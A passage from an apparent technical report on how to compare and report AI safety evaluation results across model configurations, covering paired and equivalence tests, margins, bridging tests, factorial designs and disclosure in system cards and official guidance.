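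*Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) describes a real case of this problem, a comparison of flow laboratories in which every laboratory passed. The meter they shared was so sensitive to swirling flow that its uncertainty was up to 12 times that of a laboratory's own equipment, so the passes were almost no evidence for the laboratories' claims. The paper recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for comparisons that are too imprecise to test a laboratory's claim. NIST also checks precision separately, typically requiring the uncertainty to be less than a third of the permitted error. With a permitted error of 3 pp, the host would need an uncertainty below 1 pp, so neither of its tests would have been precise enough.

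Evaluators also lack a reliable reference value, $x_{\text{ref}}$. If no such value exists, European Accreditation's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026), which cover groups of up to seven laboratories, allow scores for information only. Averaging six hosts' refusal rates wouldn't solve this, because the average of so few results is quite uncertain.

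### From "A is safe" to "B is safe"

A deployer usually wants a stronger conclusion than compatibility. The developer tested configuration A, the deployer runs configuration B, and the deployer would like to rely on A's score. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The measurand is the same for A and B, apart from one named change.
2. The scoring is equally accurate for both.
3. The test prompts represent the requests that B will receive.
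4. On those prompts, B's rate of safe answers is at most $m$ percentage points below A's.

For example, if A's rate is at least 93% and $m$ is 2 percentage points, B's rate is at least 91%. The deployer still has to decide whether 91% is safe enough.

Premise 1 is false if the configurations also differ in a way that nobody noticed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% on a set of capability benchmarks, against 57.2% for the original. In a spot check on a different engine, the same build showed a much smaller drop, which suggests that a bug in the first engine, and not only quantization, lowered the score. To fix such a comparison, evaluators can check the full settings and logged inputs of both configurations, then either remove the extra difference or include it in the claim.

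Even correctly naming the compression method may not describe a configuration precisely enough to compare scores. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) made GPTQ and AWQ builds of four models, using five samples of calibration text, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher. A deployer who converts the model again with the same method therefore has a new build, and the old comparison may not apply to it.

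Premise 2 fails if the scoring rule changes or if one judge makes different errors on the two configurations. Singh raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs by changing the filter that extracts the final answer. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring both sets of saved outputs with the same filter. That doesn't help when a judge's accuracy depends on the configuration, as in *Remembering More, Risking More*, where the judge raised more false alarms about agents with memory. Evaluators then need human labels for both configurations so they can correct each score separately.

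Refuting premise 3 requires finding a kind of request that B receives, that the test left out, and that B handles worse. Litvak's phishing prompt, for example, worked well until the senders registered domains that matched their links. Adding such requests to the test repairs the premise only for the kinds of request someone has thought of. Singh found a more basic fault in some runs on a public leaderboard. A model and its compressed copy had no test questions in common, so their difference in score partly reflected the questions, and readers who saw only the totals couldn't have known this.

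Premise 4 is false if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies above $m$, and B then needs its own safety case. If the interval includes $m$, the premise is unproven, and testing more prompts may settle it.

### Using the same prompts twice

Suppose an evaluator runs 400 harmful prompts on A and B, with these results:

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 290 | 30 | 320 |
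| A unsafe | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

A is safe on 80.0% of the prompts and B on 78.0%, so the rate of unsafe answers rises by 2.0 pp. Let $b$ be the 30 prompts that changed from safe to unsafe, $c$ the 22 that changed the other way, and $n$ the total number of prompts. The standard error of the shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.13 - 0.0004}{400}} = 1.8 \text{ pp}$$

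If the evaluator had used a different 400 prompts for each configuration and got the same two totals, the standard error would have been higher, at 2.9 pp, because one set might have been harder than the other. With shared prompts, a hard prompt is hard for both configurations, so its difficulty mostly cancels out of the difference. The correlation $r$ in the compatibility formula captures this effect. Unpaired sets would need about 1,000 prompts each to match the precision of these 400 shared prompts.

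The advantage of pairing is often larger. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, a typical unpaired test would need about four times as many questions as a paired one. Pairing requires no extra runs, but it requires records that match the two answers to each prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper on extended reasoning, didn't link the outcomes of 5,000 problems across conditions, so its equivalence test had to use three run-level averages.

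McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose verdicts changed. If A and B are equally safe, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 30 or more heads in 52 tosses is about 17%, and the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is about 33%. The evaluator therefore has no statistically significant evidence that B is less safe.

The test can detect small losses with enough data. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions and stored its intermediate attention results in 8 bits instead of 16. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but a fall that large would happen by chance fewer than twice in 100,000 tries.

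The number of changed verdicts is a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. In the same experiments, 9.0% of verdicts changed in that degraded setup, and 8.7% changed in an 8-bit build with no detectable loss. Repeating the original run changed 1.3%. Kaya's 8-bit null comparison showed the same pattern. Equal scores also don't show that the answers stayed the same. Singh found 145 combinations of compressed model and task with exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them some answers had changed between right and wrong.

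In a safety evaluation, someone should still read the changed answers. If the 30 new failures in the example are about explosives and the 22 improvements are about rude jokes, a net shift of 2 percentage points understates the problem.

An overall score can also hide a drop in one category. Kübler and colleagues therefore combine results from several benchmarks in three ways. For one 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B, pooling all the questions showed no significant drop (p = 0.21), but a test based on the benchmark with the clearest drop showed a significant one (p = 0.014). An evaluator could apply the same methods to categories of harm, though running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

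### "No significant difference" and "equivalent"

A nonsignificant result from McNemar's test does not show that B is as safe as A. With only ten prompts, the test would rarely find a significant difference even if B were less safe. The compatibility test and $E_n$ share this weakness, because results with larger uncertainties pass more easily. A deployer needs the stricter condition that IUPAC (2021) calls *metrological equivalence of measurement results*, which requires results to be compatible and each acceptable for the same intended use.

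The usual statistical way to show equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). The evaluator chooses a margin $m$, then tests separately whether the data rule out an increase in unsafe answers of $m$ or more and whether they rule out a decrease that large. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the configurations are equivalent within $\pm m$. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

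In the example, the 90% interval is $2.0 \pm 1.645 \times 1.8$, or about −1.0 to +5.0 pp:

| Margin | p-value for ruling out an increase of $m$ | p-value for ruling out a decrease of $m$ | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 pp | 0.50 | 0.01 | Not established |
| ±5 pp | 0.048 | below 0.001 | Only just |

Before rounding, the upper end of the interval is 4.96 pp. If one more prompt had changed from safe to unsafe, it would have been 5.2 pp, and the test at ±5 pp would have failed too. So the same 400 prompts show no significant difference, don't establish equivalence within ±2 pp, and barely establish it within ±5 pp.

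About 71% of Singh's 1,707 comparisons were ambiguous, showing neither a statistically significant difference nor equivalence within ±2 pp. A comparison can also show both, because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter. Gringras found, for example, that the pooled effect of ReAct was statistically significant but equivalent to zero within ±2 pp.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often the verdicts differ. If A and B differ on a share $p_d$ of prompts but are equally safe overall, Singh's formula is

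$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

For $p_d$ = 13%, as in the example, and a margin of 2 pp, this gives 2,010 prompts. Singh presents the result as the number that gives TOST an 80% chance of success, but it gives that chance to each of the two tests separately. TOST requires both to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time with 2,010 prompts. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the number to about 2,780. A deployer who only needs to rule out a loss of safety can skip the other test and use 2,010.

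If B really is slightly worse, the test needs more prompts. If the true loss is 1 percentage point, ruling out a loss of 2 points takes about 8,000 prompts.

### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of language-model variants for equivalence. Five pairs passed with a margin of 0.02 on prediction error, and all ten passed with a margin of 0.03.

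Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. This is reasonable for translation quality but would be a poor justification in a safety evaluation, because a difference that raters can't reliably see in single answers may still harm many people. Gringras chose 2 pp as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and also reported results for 1, 3 and 5 pp.

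The margin for a refusal rate can be based on the expected number of harmful answers. If an app receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and refuses 95% of them, it fails to refuse 500. A drop of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate would add 200 failures, an increase of 40%. If the app refused only 70%, the same drop would raise failures from 3,000 to 3,200, an increase of 7%. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 percentage points to compare the two languages, and counts four models' results as equivalent across them despite statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points. For an app that refuses 95% of harmful requests, that margin would let failures almost triple.

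Whatever the reasoning behind the margin, the evaluator should write it down before running the test. Otherwise, anyone can choose a margin of 5 pp after seeing an interval that ends at 4.96 pp. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a numerical margin in advance.

### A new test or a bridging test

The evidence on quantization supports giving every configuration its own full safety test, since nobody could have predicted the shifts in Kaya's 4-bit builds from the number of bits. But a popular open-weight model has thousands of configurations, and hosts update their engines all the time. If each change required a full test, most changes would go untested.

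The alternative is a bridging test, which runs a smaller set of prompts on both the new configuration and the fully tested one. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does something similar for temperature. It compares five models at temperature 0 and at their default settings, using a margin of 5% of the scale. The comparison covers six languages, chosen to range from widely used to poorly resourced.

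Bridging is easiest to justify for mild changes. Kübler and colleagues found that moving Llama 3.1 8B to an older type of GPU changed 2.7% of verdicts. If refusals changed at a similar rate, ruling out a loss of 2 percentage points would take about 420 prompts, compared with 2,010 for the build in the example.

Kübler and colleagues recommend shrinking the set further by dropping prompts whose scores are unlikely to change, since McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two configurations disagree. They ran the original model ten times at a moderate temperature on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and removed those whose score never varied. The remaining 6,807 questions accounted for 86% of the score changes that a 4-bit build later caused and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit attention setting.

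For a safety claim, the missing 11% to 14% matter. Suppose 250 of the 400 prompts look stable and the evaluator tests B on only 50 of those. Even if none of the 50 changes, B could still give unsafe answers to nearly 6% of the stable-looking prompts, which would add about 3.6 pp to the overall rate. A margin of 2 pp would then depend on assuming that these prompts stay stable under B. That assumption is plausible for a new GPU, which mostly affects near-ties, but much less so for a new system prompt or scaffold, which can change the answer to a request the model had always refused.

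Bridging tests also shouldn't form a chain. If B is equivalent to A within ±2 pp and C is equivalent to B within ±2 pp, C could still be 4 pp worse than A. After five such updates, the loss could reach 10 pp even though every test passed. Each new version should therefore be compared with the configuration that had the full test.

A bridging test seems sufficient for a change of hardware or a minor engine update, provided the test includes borderline prompts and the same judge works equally well on both configurations. A new quantized build needs a larger paired test. Changes that add instructions, tools or model calls need a full test, because they can shift the score and also invalidate the old prompts and judge.

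### Which configurations to test

An evaluator who can run only a few full tests has to choose them to suit the claim. Testing the most used configurations gives a good estimate of the average over users but may miss a rare, unsafe one. For a claim about minimum safety, testing the configurations that experts expect to be worst makes more sense, although experts can guess wrong. For example, Kaya's 4-bit Llama build complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, although many people would have expected it to comply with more.

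Testing the most different configurations covers the widest range. If a model behaves the same at temperatures of 0 and 1, it probably behaves similarly at 0.5. This reasoning doesn't work for builds and engines, because they don't fall on a scale as temperatures do.

A fractional factorial design spreads a few tests evenly over many combinations. Four settings with three levels each have $3^4 = 81$ combinations, which would require 32,400 answers with 400 prompts. These nine require 3,600:

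| Test | Precision | Engine | System prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit | vLLM | None | 0 |
| 2 | 16-bit | SGLang | Cautious | 0.7 |
| 3 | 16-bit | llama.cpp | Permissive | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8-bit | vLLM | Cautious | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8-bit | SGLang | Permissive | 0 |
| 6 | 8-bit | llama.cpp | None | 0.7 |
| 7 | 4-bit | vLLM | Permissive | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4-bit | SGLang | None | 1.0 |
| 9 | 4-bit | llama.cpp | Cautious | 0 |

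Every level appears three times, and every pair of levels from two different settings appears exactly once. To estimate the effect of 4-bit precision, the evaluator compares the average score on tests 7 to 9 with the average score on tests 1 to 3, and the other settings balance out. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline would also take nine tests, but each effect would depend on only two of them.

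The design works well only if the effects are roughly additive. Suppose the permissive prompt lowers the refusal rate by 9 pp on the 4-bit build and has no effect on the others. Only test 7 would show the drop, and it would lower the averages for 4-bit precision, vLLM, the permissive prompt and a temperature of 0.7 by 3 pp each. The evaluator would wrongly attribute part of the drop to the engine and the temperature. Litvak found an interaction of this kind between system prompts and task wordings, whereas Prasad and Pal found no systematic interaction between precision and temperature.

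A 27-test version keeps the average effect of each setting separate from interactions between pairs. It still can't estimate all of those interactions, because there are 33 unknowns (the overall average, eight level effects and 24 pairwise effects) and only 27 tests. If an evaluator already suspects that two particular settings interact, testing all nine combinations of those settings while holding the others fixed is better.

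The worst of the 81 combinations probably won't be among the nine tested. The evaluator can add up the estimated effects to predict which untested combination is worst, then test it directly with new prompts. If its refusal rate is far from the prediction, the effects aren't additive, and the predictions for the other 71 untested combinations aren't reliable.

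## What evaluation reports disclose and what guidance asks for

Evaluators have to tell readers which configurations they tested. Developers of leading models usually do this in a system card, a long document about a model's tests and risks that they publish with the model. Anthropic's 2026 releases are a useful example because the company offers one model in two configurations.

### One model under two names

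Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Because the two versions have separate names, a reader can tell which safeguards were on when the company got a result.

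They don't tell the reader everything. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. But that is an average over ordinary use, and a refusal test consists largely of the requests that safeguards look for. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 60% of the prompts in such a test go to Opus 4.8, which refuses 98% of them, and that Fable 5 refuses 90% of the rest. The service as a whole then refuses

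$$0.6 \times 98 + 0.4 \times 90 = 94.8\%$$

The 94.8% refusal rate is for the Fable 5 service, including its fallback model, not for Fable's weights alone. If Anthropic switched to a different fallback model, the rate could change without any change to Fable.

Safeguards also change between versions. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that it allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A refusal rate for hacking requests measured on Fable 5 therefore doesn't apply to Fable 5.1. Version 5.2 added an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast. A careful buyer would ask which mode the safety tests used.

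A developer can mislabel configurations in its own report. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Anyone who had copied those figures before the correction had the right numbers for the wrong configuration. Anthropic listed the changes in a public changelog, which is much better than replacing the file without notice.

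The *System Card* (2026) for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles a bridging test, but the two systems are different models, so the comparison can't isolate one named change. The claim about alignment properties has to rest on tests of Opus 5 itself.

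### How often the settings are missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked public reporting on a much larger scale, using a tool they built to collect evaluation results from leaderboards, papers and developers. They covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting they consider necessary to reproduce a result. Where they could pair a developer's own report with an outsider's, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

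Those figures probably make developers look somewhat worse than they are. The tool reads structured records, mostly from a community repository, and a setting that a developer mentions deep inside a PDF may never have reached the record. The 96.5% is also a strict count, since one missing setting is enough. On the other hand, the settings that the check mainly uses are temperature, top-p, maximum output length, prompt template and reasoning. None of these identifies the build or the engine. A report could state all five and still leave open the 17 pp that separated the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B. (Academic papers have a similar gap, as the survey of inference engines showed.)

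Readers can seldom fill the gaps from a second source, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in configuration are a likely cause, but nobody can check this without the settings.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) raises the separate concern that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the developer chose the reported benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out. Stating the configuration in full doesn't solve this, because a developer could describe one configuration completely and still omit others that did worse.

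### What official guidance covers

American guidance on how to run and report these tests is still mostly in draft. CAISI published NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 for technical staff at companies that develop, deploy or evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It concentrates on capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other behaviour, such as robustness. CAISI asked readers which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging, so it evidently didn't regard the question as settled. The draft doesn't seem to have become final. In early December 2026, NIST's list of recent news included newer drafts but no finished AI 800-2. (NIST AI 800-3, on benchmark and generalized accuracy, is a separate report about statistics.)

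Two of the newer drafts cover other kinds of test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own goals. This would suit the phone app's company, which needs to know about its app and not about the model in general. The drawback is that a test made to measure for one company is hard to compare with anyone else's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about uplift, which is how much better people can carry out a task with an AI system than without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

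The most detailed finished guidance is the *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network completed it in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

NAAIMES divides a test into producing the answers and scoring them. Scoring should always stay the same, with the same criteria, grading instructions and grader for every system. Otherwise a difference between two scores may come from the grading. How strictly to standardize the production of answers depends on the purpose:

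| Purpose | How to produce the answers |
|---|---|
| Find out whether the 4-bit build refuses less often than the original | Keep prompts and settings identical for both |
| Find out the most a model can do | Adapt prompts and settings to each model |
| Predict how the phone app will behave | Copy the app's prompt, settings and tools |

Two evaluators can therefore follow the guidance and get very different scores for the same model, which is fine as long as each states the purpose and settings of its evaluation.

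The rule about scoring is sound, but it isn't enough for comparing configurations, because the same grader can make different errors on each, as the judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* did. The human check that NAAIMES recommends for graders would catch this only if it included a sample from each configuration.

Like METR, NAAIMES asks evaluators to tune on different questions from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final run, but it calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. Applied to the developer's 400 prompts, this split would leave about 100 for the final run, and the standard error of a 95% refusal rate would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.1. A developer who tunes nothing can use all 400 for the final run.

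NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider and any known serving details, the exact version of the test code, the inference settings, the prompt templates and the scoring settings. It also asks them to state whether safeguards were on and to report the uncertainty. An evaluator who followed this guidance would probably record most of what mattered in the earlier experiments.

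The 95%, however, falls outside the scope of NAAIMES, which excludes safeguard tests and names refusal testing as an example. It also excludes evaluations of agents and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. It refers readers to other organizations' guidance on agents and uplift, but not on safeguard or propensity tests. These exclusions are understandable in a first document focused on automated capability tests, but they cover much of what people usually mean by a safety score.

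The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with safety. Carro and colleagues report that it requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires these evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the usual sense of these terms, the developer's 95% has internal validity if it reflects the model's behaviour rather than a fault such as answers cut off after 16 tokens. It is reproducible if another laboratory with the same setup gets about the same figure. It has external validity if it also holds outside the test, and an evaluator can't demonstrate this without saying where. The 95% might hold for the developer's own chat service but not for the phone app.

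NIST has complained that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting". It also lists as an open research question how well pre-release tests predict post-release risks. The science therefore does not yet support a requirement to demonstrate external validity. For now, the most an evaluator can honestly do is test a realistic configuration and report which one was tested.

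### Formats for plans and records

Of the two proposed formats, *Evaluation Cards* mainly covers existing results, while *PREP-Eval* starts before anyone runs the test.

Reuel and colleagues derived their format from 52 papers on evaluation practice and from interviews with people who run or use evaluations. The format identifies each score by up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a part of it and the metric. In their example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as published by Artificial Analysis. Under the same format, a company could not quote a refusal rate for fraud requests as if it covered all harmful requests.

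The card also shows whether the developer or an outsider produced the result, and flags differences in setup between reports. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields blank because earlier forms required a lot of manual work and few people adopted them. That's a reasonable tradeoff for a format that has to cover thousands of models, provided the card shows blank fields as blank. A buyer who sees a blank next to "prompt template" can then ask about it.

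PREP-Eval has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Before collecting data, the evaluator files the project plan in a repository that timestamps it. The evaluator may depart from the plan but must explain every departure in a report filed at the end of the last phase. Medicine introduced this kind of registration because drug companies had hidden unfavourable results, and Carro and colleagues see the same incentives in AI.

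A registered plan would stop the developer from quietly dropping the phone app from its claim after seeing the app's 70% result. A private registration protects against this less well than a public one, because outsiders don't know there is a plan to ask for. The plan also has to name the target of the evaluation and the acceptable uncertainty, so a team that takes it seriously will specify most of the measurand.

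Carro and colleagues don't recommend the protocol for very short timelines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. A bridging test after every engine update would count as routine. One registered plan could specify the margin and cover all of these bridging tests in advance.

### "Refuses 95%" as a full result

The example below shows how the developer's claim might look with everything stated. The details are invented, except that the test still has 400 prompts and 380 refusals.

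| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Share of undisguised English requests for help with fraud, weapons, harassment or hacking (equally weighted) that the model refuses on the first attempt. An answer that refuses but also gives usable help doesn't count as a refusal. |
| Weights | The published 16-bit file, identified by its hash |
| Serving | vLLM, with its version number and the type of GPU; the published chat template, checked against the logged tokens |
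| Instructions and tools | No system prompt, including default text; no scaffold, tools or filter |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, one answer per prompt, up to 2,000 tokens |
| Judge | Two people read every answer, and a third settled disagreements |
| Reference | A frozen open-weight model, which refused 354 of the same 400 prompts (88.5%) in the same setup |
| Value | 380 of 400, or 95.0% (fraud 91, weapons 99, harassment 94, hacking 96, out of 100 each) |
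| Uncertainty | 92.4% to 96.7% for the choice of prompts (95% Wilson interval). The two readers disagreed on 12 answers; depending on how those count, the value lies between 93.3% and 96.3%. |
| Repeat run | 378 of 400 on a second machine |
| Not covered | Quantized builds, other engines, added system prompts, tools, disguised requests, other languages, repeated attempts, further training |

The line about disputed answers is simple to calculate. The third reader counted 7 of the 12 disputed answers as refusals, so the other 373 refusals were undisputed. The total therefore ranges from 373 to 385 of 400, depending on how many of the disputed answers are counted as refusals.

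The reference model is the frozen standard proposed in the section on traceability. A laboratory that gets 70% from it, rather than the developer's 88.5%, knows that its setup or readers differ from the developer's. A value agreed on by several laboratories would be better than the developer's, but nobody has yet organized laboratories to produce one for refusals.

Splitting the value by category changes what the app company should conclude. Its users are more likely to encounter fraud than weapons, and the value for fraud is 91% (interval about 84% to 95%). The bank-password prompt is in the weakest of the four categories.

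The list of what the result doesn't cover is the part a deployer most needs, and it includes almost everything distinctive about the phone app. A developer might hesitate to print the list because it reads like a disclaimer, but a short version fits next to the headline figure: "With no system prompt or tools, the 16-bit model refused 380 of 400 plain harmful requests in English (95%, interval 92% to 97%). We have not tested compressed copies or apps built on the model."

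### Objections to fuller reports

The evaluator's software already has some of the details in the table, namely the file hash, engine version, template and sampling settings. It can save them automatically, so cost is a poor reason to omit them. Cost is a fair objection to human readers, repeat runs and a reference model, which take substantial time and money. NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. The uncertainty budget suggests starting with the details that software can save automatically, because naming the build and engine helped far more there than adding prompts.

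Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval may take more resources than other approaches, but argue that some of its planning is work evaluators would otherwise do later. For example, a team that finds out early that 400 prompts can't settle its question can avoid paying people to read 400 answers.

Trade secrecy is a more serious problem, especially for hosts and app companies. A system prompt may have taken months to develop, and a host's way of batching requests may be why it can charge less than its competitors. Instead of publishing everything, a host could give each serving configuration a public label, such as "configuration 14", and change the label whenever it changes the build, engine or filter. It could give an auditor the details in a confidential annex. Customers could then see that the host had tested configuration 14 and was now running 17, without learning anything about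 the engine.

A company can register a secret system prompt without revealing it. It adds a long random string to the prompt, computes the hash of the whole text and publishes the hash with the score. The random string stops outsiders from guessing likely prompts and checking each guess against the hash. An auditor who later receives the prompt and the string can recompute the hash and confirm that this is the text the company registered. The auditor still has to check that the evaluator used this prompt in the test and that the app uses it now.

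Confidential annexes work only if the public part contains enough information to be useful. The public part of the US government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models does not. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finished the framework but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The government later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some details of such tests may deserve protection, but if the metrics are secret, an outsider who hears that a model did well can't tell what the test measured.

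Security is a better reason to withhold certain details. A list of prompts that got past a filter shows others how to get past it, and later models can be trained on a published test set. Naming the precision or the engine carries much less risk. An attacker can download ten builds of an open-weight model and find the most compliant one without the report, so leaving these details out mainly hurts deployers who would have avoided that build. For a hosted service, however, disclosing the filter's exact threshold could save an attacker a lot of trial and error.

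Tiered disclosure handles most of this. The public gets the measurand, the configuration or its label, the value, the uncertainty and the exclusions, while auditors also get the prompts, the answers and the filter settings. Parts of this system already exist. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to share a registered plan only with secure third parties or review boards, Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk report, and NIST is starting a programme that gives researchers a sequestered testbed for evaluations. A company shouldn't be able to move the list of exclusions into the confidential tier, because deployers need the list and it is of almost no use to attackers.

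The eleven rows for each score can be kept out of a system card's main text. This addresses the last objection, which is that few app companies will study a long system card and the rows would make it even longer. Reuel and colleagues store results as structured records and show them in two views, one for researchers and one for policy readers, so a short summary and a full record can come from the same data.

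A short program could also compare such records field by field if the developer published its test configuration as a file and the app company kept one for its own setup. For the phone app, the program would flag the precision, engine, system prompt and tools as different from the tested setup, which would give the company a list of what to test before launch.
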